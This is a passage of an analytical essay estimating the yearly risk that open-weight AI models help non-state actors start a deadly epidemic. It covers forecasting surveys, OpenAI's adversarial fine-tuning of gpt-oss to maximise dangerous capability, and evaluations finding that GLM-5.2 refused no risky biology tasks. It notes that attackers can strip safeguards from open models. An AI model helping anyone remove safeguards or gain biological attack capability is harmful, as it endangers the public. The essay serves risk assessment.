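Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, compared with 8% and 16% for superforecasters. Experts may forget how hard their work is for a beginner, but the groups were small, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

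The two errors suggest that forecasters misjudged both the speed of progress and how test scores relate to practical ability. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews such tests and examines how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. In the surveys, for example, the first group forecast that the risk would rise to about 1.5% if a model passed the virology test. But the second group, surveyed after a model had passed, gave a median of 0.3% for a slightly broader event, and 0.2% after learning the trial's results. These were separate surveys, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the test score evidently mattered less to the second group than the first group had expected.

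People can soon check forecasts of ability, but forecasts of a rare epidemic are almost impossible to check. A year without an epidemic is only 0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.3% as if it is 1.5%, so it would take about 115 such years to favour the lower figure by four to one.

Forecasters can at least check whether their estimates of harm are consistent with one another. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports on the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran. The median expert expected zero uses of a biological weapon that would kill 100,000 people by 2050, while superforecasters expected 0.19, mostly by governments. Yet the experts gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.8%. The experts may have been thinking of accidents or much later attacks,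 but only seven of them answered the final survey on catastrophe, so neither figure deserves much weight.

### What gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 added

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated the worst that someone could do with it. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company altered the model to try to make it as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The altered versions still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk. The company concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance them.

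OpenAI was right to test an altered model, because attackers can alter one too. But o3 had matched the virologists, an ability the experts had associated with a fivefold increase in risk. The finding that the altered model was worse than o3 was therefore reassuring by OpenAI's standard but much less so by the experts' standard. The laboratory trial, in which participants could use OpenAI's leading models, supports OpenAI's interpretation so far. OpenAI's conclusion still applies only to gpt-oss and the open models of August 2025.

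GLM-5.2 was much stronger. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Anyone can therefore download a model that is newer and probably better than those in the Active Site trial. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

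SaferAI, a non-profit, ran a second evaluation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and that the model refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks. Z.ai had published no safety framework for it. The refusal rate matters mostly for casual users, because a determined attacker could remove the safeguards anyway. The accuracy of the answers matters more for that attacker.

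GLM-5.2's release reduces the marginal harm of the next open-weight model. Suppose that GLM-5.2 alone raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.20 percentage points, and a new model alone would raise it by 0.22. Publishing the new model would then add only 0.02 points. The new model's safeguards would also prevent less harm, because anyone they stopped could use GLM-5.2 instead. If the new model alone would raise the chance by 0.60 points, publishing it would add 0.40, and GLM-5.2's existence would be a much weaker justification for doing so.

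Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases gives attackers 10% more help than the one before, the help grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, even though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution marginal. A government deciding on a rule for all developers should therefore consider the whole series, which the estimate below covers.

### The forecast as a chain

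- *Event:* in a single year, a person or group outside any government begins a deliberate attack with a disease that kills more than 100,000 people.
- *Role of open weights:* the attack would have failed without help from an open-weight model.

The yearly chance is roughly the number of serious attempts, times the share that open-weight models substantially help, times how much that help adds to the chance of success.

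The historical record is a weak guide to the number of attempts. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both had biological programmes, but neither relied mainly on contagious diseases. An estimate of one serious attempt every five years, or 0.2 a year, allows for undiscovered plots and for people whom AI might encourage. A recent reason for concern comes from Gounder (2026), who writes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had found five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work. The cases don't establish that any of the scientists wanted a weapon. Anthropic could see and block this use only because Claude is a hosted model.

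The 30% figure for the share of attempts that open-weight models help is a guess. Their privacy and weak safeguards would attract attackers, but some attackers would use a hosted model or no model at all. Help that attackers could easily have got elsewhere doesn't count.

Suppose, with the laboratory trial as a starting point, that a current open-weight model adds five percentage points to an attacker's chance of completing the laboratory work, and that one in five who complete it could also manage everything the trial made easy, including secrecy. GovAI estimates that about one in five attacks with a working virus would grow into an epidemic, and most of the epidemics in its model kill more than 100,000 people. The open-weight model would then raise an attacker's chance of causing an epidemic by about 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

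Multiplying the central guesses gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.00012, or 0.012% a year. The last column of the table shows the result when one link varies and the other two keep their central values.

| Link | Low | Central | High | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.06% |
| Share that open weights help | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.004% to 0.024% |
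| Added chance of success | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.001% to 0.12% |

The forecast depends most on the added chance of success, whose range changes the answer a hundredfold, compared with twentyfold for the number of attempts and sixfold for the share helped. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen. For someone who thinks serious attempts might be as rare as one in a thousand years, the number of attempts would matter most. That person would also see little reason to worry about better models unless the models made more people want to try.

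Setting every link to its low value gives 0.0001%, and setting every link to its high value gives 1.2%. Such extremes are unlikely if the links are independent. In that case, if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined 90% range is roughly 0.0007% to 0.2%. The upper end would be higher if the links' values tend to be high together.

The forecast should be the average over this range, about 0.05% a year (1 in 2,000), which is roughly four times the central figure. At GovAI's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths in such an epidemic, that would be about 1,250 expected deaths a year from all open-weight models together.

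This forecast is much lower than GovAI's estimate that AI could raise the yearly risk from lone attackers by nearly a percentage point. GovAI assumed abilities that the trial did not find, and it counted help from all AI, not only the extra help from open weights. Its 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%. When 11 experts and superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers, their median was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%. They broadly agreed with GovAI, but they all used its model, so their estimates would also omit any link it left out.

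### An early sign

We can't usefully score a forecast of 1 in 2,000 after only a few years without an attack, but we can test the step that most affects the forecast by repeating the laboratory trial.

- *Test:* by the end of 2028, a research group publishes a repeat of the Active Site trial with at least 300 novices. Half can use an open-weight model, with its safeguards off, and half have only the internet.
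- *Event:* the share who complete all three core tasks is at least ten percentage points higher in the group with the model.
- *If nobody runs such a trial:* the forecast is void.
- *Forecast:* 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 45%.

The larger group is necessary because a repeat with 153 people could easily miss a real gap of ten points. The forecast is higher than the survey by Parry and colleagues would suggest. They asked forecasters what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models, and the median answer was that 7% of the people with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half the answers for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, but the result can't be predicted that precisely, since in a group of 77 only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. The forecasters also answered before the reanalysis found that bad advice, which newer models give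 less often, explained some of the failures.

A gap of 20 points, four times the five-point gain assumed in the chain, would raise the forecast of an attack from about 0.05% to 0.2% a year. Parry's forecasters expected a smaller proportional change. Their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their estimate also covers accidents and attacks by governments, which depend much less on what novices can do. If the gap were close to zero again, the forecast for attacks by novices should fall well below 0.05%, but estimating the risk from trained biologists would need a separate trial.
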